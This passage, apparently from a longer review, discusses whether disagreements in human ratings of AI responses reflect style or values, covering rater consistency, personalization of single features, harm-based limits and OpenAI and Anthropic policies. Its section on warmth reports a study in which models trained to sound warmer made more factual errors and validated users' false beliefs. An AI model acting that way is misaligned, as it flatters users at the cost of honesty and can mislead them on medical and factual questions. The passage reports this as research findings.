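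Fradkin and colleagues include assertive and tentative wording among their style features, and they call every difference between users a difference in taste. This is normal in economics, where "taste" means anything that influences a choice. If a user objected to overconfident answers on principle, the objection would therefore appear in the results as a taste for tentative answers, and the model has no way to distinguish it from a purely stylistic preference.

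For many purposes, a developer can please people without knowing why they choose one response over another, as long as the features they like keep appearing together. In simulations, picking the best of ten models' answers for each user and prompt beat the strongest single model 65% of the time, compared with 54% for a system that used only the prompt. But when a new kind of response separates those features, past votes become an unreliable guide, because the same record is compatible with either a 69% or a 31% chance of approval.

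Estimating one person's weights is also difficult. PRISM participants had a median of six conversations each. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights from two random halves of those conversations, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. Simulations showed that so few conversations would produce this result even if people's preferences were stable. The best source of personal information, participants' earlier comments about length and format, improved predictions of which response they would prefer by only 0.13 percentage points. Researchers can therefore know that a population is divided over refusals and still have little idea which side a given user is on.

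### Ratings with no settled preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some ratings express neither taste nor values, disputing the calculation's assumption that people have weights at all. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political question, asked at different times, were only weakly related. Converse inferred that these people had no opinion and had answered because they were asked. Such answers are called non-attitudes.

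In the formula, a rater with a non-attitude has zero for both weights and chooses at random. With a constructed preference, the weights depend on what happens to be on the rater's mind. Neither is visible in a single vote. Suppose 60% of raters favour a warning and choose it three times in four, while the other 40% choose at random. The warning then wins 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 50% = 65% of the votes, the same share as if every rater mildly preferred it and chose it 65% of the time.

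Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking for this before training on the data. Raters would judge some items twice, see some requests reworded, and see some responses in a different order. Developers would then drop or discount ratings that show no preference, treat constructed ones with caution, and keep the stable ones at full strength. (These checks cannot catch raters who apply the same word in different senses, since each of them may be perfectly consistent.)

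Inconsistent ratings can shift the overall result even when there are many raters. In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two similar requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor. More consistent raters judged the requests more harmful, by 13 points out of 100, so the inconsistency did not just average out. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

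That result calls for caution for two reasons. Someone who rates everything at 100 is perfectly consistent, so the link between consistency and severity may be partly mechanical. And a developer who removed the inconsistent raters would give stricter people more say over what counts as harmful, which is a decision about values. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

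For the PRISM ratings, they called an unstable score a non-attitude if the content offered nothing to have a preference about, as with an exchange of greetings, and a constructed preference if it raised real considerations. Almost by definition, then, value-laden content produced mostly constructed preferences, so this result does not show that people's judgments about values are less firm than their tastes.

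Critics of the non-attitudes view can argue that a person who chooses A in three contexts out of four weakly prefers A, and that training on that preference is reasonable. Ghafouri and colleagues agree when the person is weighing legitimate considerations differently from one occasion to the next. They object only when the person had no preference to begin with, or when the choice depended on something irrelevant, such as the order of the responses.

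This rival view leaves less disagreement to sort, because some of it reflects neither style nor values. But it doesn't help much with sorting the rest into style and values. Someone who has always hated bullet points would pass every consistency check, while the rater who wavered over the Kanye answer failed one despite seeming to hold real views about balance and evasion.

### Studies that measured values separately

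A researcher needs separate evidence of a person's values to show that a choice came from one of them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* is one of the few studies to collect it. Before seeing any advice, its 121 participants completed a standard questionnaire in which they rated how much they resembled 21 short descriptions of people with different values. The researchers then wrote advice on eight dilemmas in which each option served a different value. One dilemma was whether to attend a close friend's birthday or stay home to prepare a work presentation.

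The study separated an adviser's decision from the reasons for it. For a participant who valued caring for friends above achievement, one adviser recommended going to the party because being there shows care. Another recommended going because it would enhance the participant's reputation. A third recommended staying home because a lasting friendship does not require overextending oneself.

In 40% of choices about whom to consult, participants picked the adviser who shared their reasons but made the opposite decision. They picked the adviser who shared both 31% of the time, and the one who shared only their decision 29% of the time. The most popular adviser therefore recommended the option that seemed to conflict with participants' own values. Inferring those values from the recommendations participants liked would often have led to the opposite conclusion about what they valued.

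It is less clear that the shared reasons attracted people. When two advisers recommended the same decision, matching reasons made no detectable difference. The study had no adviser that opposed the participant's values in both decision and reasons, so we can't tell whether people wanted arguments from their own values or just enjoyed hearing the other side. The researchers also inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire instead of asking participants what they would do.

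Participants could write a reply to a friend themselves or let an adviser draft it. Those whose questionnaires showed the largest gaps between the competing values declined the draft 41% of the time, compared with 16% for those with the smallest gaps. People with firm priorities may be more reluctant to let an AI speak for them. This analysis was exploratory and concerns how strongly people rank their values rather than which values they hold.

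*Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) used a less direct measure, a single item from the PRISM survey. It compared participants who thought it important that an AI reflect their values or cultural perspectives with those who thought this less important. An automatic classifier scored each response for qualities such as reasoning, nuance and curiosity (asking questions to understand the other person). Well-reasoned and nuanced responses were the most popular overall, but participants who wanted an AI to reflect their values cared less about reasoning and nuance, and more about curiosity, than the other participants did.

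A view about what AI should be like appears to go with a preference about how it responds, which makes sense because an assistant has to ask about people's values before it can reflect them. But careful reasoning usually takes more words, and the analysis did not control for length. Chen and colleagues found in the same dataset that participants who rated this item highly gave less credit for length, so their weaker preference for careful reasoning may partly be impatience with long answers. The item also doesn't measure which values a person holds, since a devout participant and a secular one could both give it the top score.

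Kyrychenko and colleagues report another pattern that suggests divided opinion. Curious responses were more likely than others to get the highest score in a conversation, but their average score was slightly lower. This could happen if some people love curiosity in a response and others dislike it. A dataset that keeps only the winning response would show that some people love these responses, but not that others dislike them.

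*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking through a dilemma with a language model temporarily shifts people's reported priorities towards personal concerns, such as independence and success, even when the model is told not to advocate any value or recommend an action. A questionnaire completed after a chat might therefore partly reflect the chat. PRISM and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* avoided this by asking about values first, although participants' values may still have shifted by the time they made their choices.

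The studies thus differ a good deal in what they mean by a person's values and in how they learned about them.

| Source | Whose choices | Where the values came from |
|---|---|---|
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Invented users | Assigned by the researchers |
| Ghate and colleagues | Invented users | Real survey answers, combined with assigned style preferences |
| Fradkin and colleagues | LMArena visitors | Not measured; tastes inferred from votes |
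| Chen and colleagues | PRISM participants | Stated priorities for AI, collected before the ratings |
| Kyrychenko and colleagues | PRISM participants | One survey item about AI, collected before the ratings |
| *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* | 121 recruited participants | A general values questionnaire, completed before the choices |

Only *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* measured people's general values independently of AI, and it varied the substance of advice rather than hedges, caveats or tone. A direct test of the argument would combine that paper's questionnaire with pairs of responses where people's taste in style and their values would favor different answers. Researchers could first ask people about paternalism in ordinary life, for example whether the law should make adult cyclists wear helmets. Weeks later, the same people would choose between a short answer with a courteous warning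 and a longer one without it, for themselves and for a stranger. If opponents of helmet laws kept choosing the longer answer in both cases, and supporters did not, a taste for brevity could not explain the difference.

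## What follows for letting users adjust an assistant

Developers could let users control style freely and keep values fixed, or adjustable only within limits, if every disagreement about AI responses were wholly about style or wholly about values. A preference for short paragraphs harms nobody, and a developer can satisfy it without asking about anyone's religion or politics. Values are riskier to adjust. An assistant that learns a user's political views and repeats them may leave the user more certain but no better informed, and some people hold values that are dangerous to others.

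Letting users adjust an assistant's style goes wrong when the developer mistakes a change in how the assistant handles risk for a change of tone. For example, a user who finds the assistant's emails wordy might pick a "brisk" setting. A month later they ask how to clear a blocked sink, and the assistant names a drain cleaner but leaves out the warning not to mix it with bleach. The user wanted shorter emails and had no view about warnings. If the developer only checked that people found the setting brisk, neither the user nor the developer decided to drop the warning.

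A developer can also be too strict. It might decide that because hedges express values, users shouldn't be able to adjust them. Then someone learning English who struggles with phrases like "it may well be the case that" can't get a plain "no" when they ask whether "advices" is a word. The plain answer puts nobody else at risk and could do the learner very little harm. Keeping the hedge against the learner's wishes, for their own good, would be mildly paternalistic.

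In both cases the developer relied on a label to judge how much harm a change could do. But a developer can't predict what will happen when users change a feature just from knowing why people disagree about it.

### Whether a rough division is good enough

A defender of the policy can reply that every workable rule makes some mistakes. Emoji use is clearly a matter of style, and help with violence clearly is not. If a developer offers twenty settings and only three are doubtful, its staff can examine those three and apply the policy to the rest. Finding out why each user wants each setting would be slow and intrusive. It might not help much either, since personal information barely improved predictions of PRISM participants' choices.

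This is a good defence of the policy. The large shares for verbosity and format in Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy suggest that many disagreements are fairly easy to deal with, even if some of those cases are mixed. But the developer has to notice which settings are doubtful, and the harm from its mistakes on those must not outweigh the policy's benefits elsewhere. Giving a million people the layout they like has some value, but probably not enough to justify removing the bleach warning for all of them.

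### Personalizing one feature at a time

Movva and colleagues tried a cautious version of the policy on Community Alignment, where they personalized a single feature:

1. They replaced the weight β in their regression with β_a, a separate weight for each rater a, and estimated τ, the standard deviation of these weights across raters. A feature with a large τ is one that raters disagree about. For paragraphs instead of bulleted lists τ was 0.42, nearly twice the figure for any other feature.
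2. They chose paragraphs versus lists as the feature to personalize, because they judged it low-risk.
3. They fitted a general model of preferences to the half of the raters who had made the fewest judgments.
4. For each of the other raters, they used between 1 and 16 conversations to estimate a personal weight for paragraphs. The estimate started from the general weight and moved away from it as the rater's choices gave reason to. Every other weight stayed the same for everybody.
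5. They predicted the rater's choices in the remaining conversations.

With 16 conversations, the personal weight improved predictions by up to 1.1% on AUC, a measure of how well a model separates chosen responses from rejected ones. This gain is small, but it comes from one feature. When the researchers had only a few conversations per rater, they got larger gains by picking ones in which the responses differed most in layout. Personalizing everything at once may predict better, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge, but neither the user nor the developer can easily see what such an assistant has adapted to.

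The second step matters most for the dispute about values, and it requires judgment rather than statistics. A large τ shows that people differ, but not that it is safe to give each of them what they want. After paragraphs, the most divisive feature was whether a response drafts a requested text in prose or as an outline, with a τ of 0.22. The feature that contrasts practical suggestions with ethical or political critique has the same τ, so by that measure alone the two are equally good candidates for user adjustment. Someone has to judge whether letting users turn off the critique is as safe as letting them turn off outlines. That may be true for a question about train times, but not for one about evicting a tenant.

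### When a warmer tone costs accuracy

The Oxford study *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026) found that models trained to sound warmer made more factual mistakes and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. Warmth may therefore not be as safe to adjust as it looks, even though *EVALUESTEER* classes it as style.

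For their preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to sound like the user's closest friend while keeping every fact. They trained five models on the rewritten replies: two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o. They then asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions, all with checkable answers.

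| Questions | Average rise in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical problems | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.2 points |
| Trivia | 4.9 points |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across tasks, and warmth training added 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, almost 12 when the user expressed sadness, and about 5 when the user expressed admiration for the model.

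In the university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), the researchers describe the warm chatbots as up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to validate false beliefs. The 30% figure is the top of the range in the paper, where error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. For questions with no emotion or false belief attached, the average rise was below that range.

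Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from one drop in the smallest model, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but controlling for length hardly changed the result. The researchers also trained two of the models on cold versions of the same conversations. Those models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, so retraining alone didn't cause the damage.

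None of this shows that a warm assistant has to be less accurate. The effect is not unique to one training method, because simply instructing two of the models to be warm also raised their error rates, though by less and less consistently. But those are only two ways of producing warmth, both fairly crude, and the models are old. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that companies may have methods that balance warmth and accuracy better. Isley and colleagues' procedure, in which a model settles its judgment before softening the wording, is some evidence that they could. (Receptiveness to another person's view is not quite the same thing as warmth, however.)

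It is also unclear which part of warmth caused the damage, because the experiment changed several parts at once. The rewriting instructions asked for a relaxed, informal manner, reassurance, and validation of the user's feelings. A model that learns to reassure people may learn to avoid telling them that they are wrong, whereas contractions and a chatty tone might be harmless.

The study still counts against letting users adjust style freely. If GPT-4o followed its instructions, each pair of training replies differed only in manner. (The researchers checked a random sample of 50 rewrites by hand.) Yet the models trained on the warm replies got more facts wrong, so changing only the style of training examples can also change a model's accuracy. This problem is separate from the one about raters' reasons, since a person may like warmth purely as a matter of taste and still get worse medical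 answers because of it. Before offering a warmth setting, a developer would need to test the assistant's accuracy at each level and tell users if any level makes it less accurate.

### Who sets the limits

One alternative is to ignore the labels and set limits according to harm. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) define personalization to include changes to an assistant's values, its manner and what it remembers about the user. They ask which aspects of its behaviour should vary between users, and how far. In their view, it may be fine for someone to have a rude or sarcastic assistant but not a racist one, and for assistants to express different political views as long as none is fascist.

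One proposal has three tiers of rules. The first restricts content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material, and nobody can lift these restrictions. The second contains any rules added by the company providing the technology, which could, for example, require an assistant to present several viewpoints on whether cannabis should be legal. In the third, users make their own choices within the limits set by the other two.

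A harm-based rule would avoid both of the earlier mistakes. It would keep the bleach warning, even under a setting called "brisk", and let the English learner have plain answers. Its main drawback is that somebody has to predict the harm from each change, which is slow and open to dispute. Kirk and colleagues call setting the limits "inherently a normative decision". The rule would also work poorly for harms that build up gradually. A year of answers that flatter a user's politics might do damage even though any one of them does almost none. The rule also does little for someone who objects to being lectured, because a lecture harms nobody in the ordinary sense.

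Kirk and colleagues suggest that users might have complete freedom over tone and style, since these "create few risks". They wrote this three years before the warmth study appeared in *Nature*, and it now seems that a harm-based rule should check tone as well.

The tiers also give the developer a good deal of power, because it decides which settings exist. It has its own interests in that decision, since a warm assistant may keep people coming back and warnings may protect it from lawsuits. OpenAI (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among the goals of its guidelines for model behaviour. A company with that goal might understandably be slow to offer a setting that removes disclaimers, whatever users thought of them.

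But when users can't adjust a feature, someone else has still chosen its setting. Kirk and colleagues complain of a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which a few raters determine how an assistant treats everyone, and mention one project where roughly 20 workers supplied 80% of the data. If users can't change how often the assistant warns them, they get a frequency that such raters partly chose. Letting users choose avoids this, but only for risks that they alone bear.

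### Separate settings, requests and reasons

A developer could also replace a single tone slider from "gentle" to "direct" with separate settings for warnings, recommendations and moral remarks. This would work better, since a person can easily want more of one and less of another. Someone could, for example, ask for blunt recommendations and keep every warning.

Separate settings are harder to build than they appear, because the developer has to train a model that can give fewer warnings without changing its hedging or accuracy. The warmth study shows how hard that can be. Many people will never open the settings menu. The settings would also lump together cases that differ in important ways. A surgeon who turns off warnings because they know about drugs will also lose warnings about tax. A switch for all warnings also treats "this may hurt your back" like "this may flood the flat below",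 although the user has a much better claim to turn off the first. Limiting the switch to warnings about the user's own risks would help, but the assistant would then have to work out who is at risk each time.

An assistant can let users override its defaults by asking, without a menu. It warns, hedges or stays neutral until someone tells it not to. This matches the distinction some PRISM participants drew between what AI should do by default and what it may do if asked. It also makes consent clearer, because a person who asks for a frank opinion has agreed to hear one. But some people don't know they can ask, or find it awkward, and an assistant that treats their silence as agreement will misread them. It can also misread people who do ask, if it mistakes something they said in a bad moment for a lasting preference.

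The last alternative is for researchers and developers who study disagreement. They would record the response feature and the rater's reason separately, and allow more than one reason, instead of classifying each disagreement as style or values. Some invented entries illustrate the benefit.

| What the rater chose | Reason given | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without a caveat | "I'm a pharmacist" | Drop such caveats for this user on questions about medicines |
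| Answer without a caveat | "Too much to read" | Shorten the caveat |
| Answer without a caveat | "What I take is up to me" | Offer a setting for warnings about the user's own risks |
| Refusal | "Better written" | Improve the writing, and not count this as a vote for refusing |

In the last row, the rater makes a non-stylistic choice for a stylistic reason, and the researcher can record both facts using two columns.

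Raters' reasons are hard to collect. Asking for them takes raters' time, and people often don't know what swayed them. Someone irritated by a warning may say that it offends their autonomy because that sounds better, and the researcher would then record a passing mood as a value. Coders also disagree about what an explanation means, and their agreement in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study was moderate. Automating the coding is difficult too. When Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had a language model read the PRISM answers one after another and build its own list of codes, the codes were useful at first but became too broad or redundant as the number of answers grew. They went back to human coding and used the model's labels for comparison.

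### What OpenAI and Anthropic let users change

OpenAI's rules combine several of these approaches. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), the company announced in October that it had reorganized the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, around five values: staying faithful to what people intend, doing as little harm as possible, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide and act for themselves, and working with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also retired most of its detailed guidance on style, and that style should now adapt to what people prefer. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), most of the remaining rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where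 people need protection.

What users can adjust therefore depends partly on how they make their wishes known.

| Behaviour | How a user can change it |
|---|---|
| Most matters of style | The model may adapt to the user's preferences |
| Approaching questions objectively | Only by explicitly asking for a particular perspective |
| Firm safety limits | Not at all |

The middle row addresses a mistake that is easy to make when learning from votes. A model that has seen a user approve of ten left-leaning answers should not conclude that they want an eleventh. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes similar safeguards. The model shouldn't treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says so, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction from the user or developer. Users should also never have to wonder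 whether they would have got a better answer without personalization. An assistant whose warmth made it less accurate would not meet this demanding standard.

The distinction between inferring and asking still depends on deciding what counts as style. If a user keeps deleting the warnings from drafts, a model that regards warnings as style could quietly stop writing them, while a model that regards them as part of minimizing harm would wait for a request. (OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so practice may differ from either.)

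The freedom that the Spec gives users is itself based on values. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that OpenAI wants models to follow instructions from the company, developers and users because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. If models obeyed only the instructions they thought good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The new Spec applies similar reasoning to individuals. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants, "risking paternalism or worse". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it.

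Mowshowitz objects to what OpenAI counted as style. OpenAI removed or cut back material that included instructions to be curious and to love humanity, and he writes that "Loving humanity is not a 'style' to then retire." OpenAI could answer that it moved the idea rather than dropped it, since care is now one of its five values. Even so, the complaint shows that style and values can be as hard to separate in a company's own rulebook as in its users' votes.

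Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character and virtue more than rules of action, as Mowshowitz points out. It also makes some behaviour adjustable. Under the version published in January 2026, users can ask for crude language or harsh feedback. They can also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, provided that nothing indicates they are at risk. Because this condition is based on harm, applying it doesn't require first deciding whether suggesting professional help is a matter of style or values.

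Product settings come closer to the simple policy. In December 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT users turn warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headings and lists up or down. It also changes the default style for everyone. In February 2026, it made GPT-5.2 Instant's responses "more measured and grounded in tone". Putting warmth and emoji in the same menu makes sense if both are matters of taste, as they probably are for most users. But warmth affected whether medical answers were right in the Oxford study, which emoji are unlikely to do. Whether ChatGPT's warmth control has the same side effect depends on how OpenAI produces the warmth, which users can't tell from the menu.
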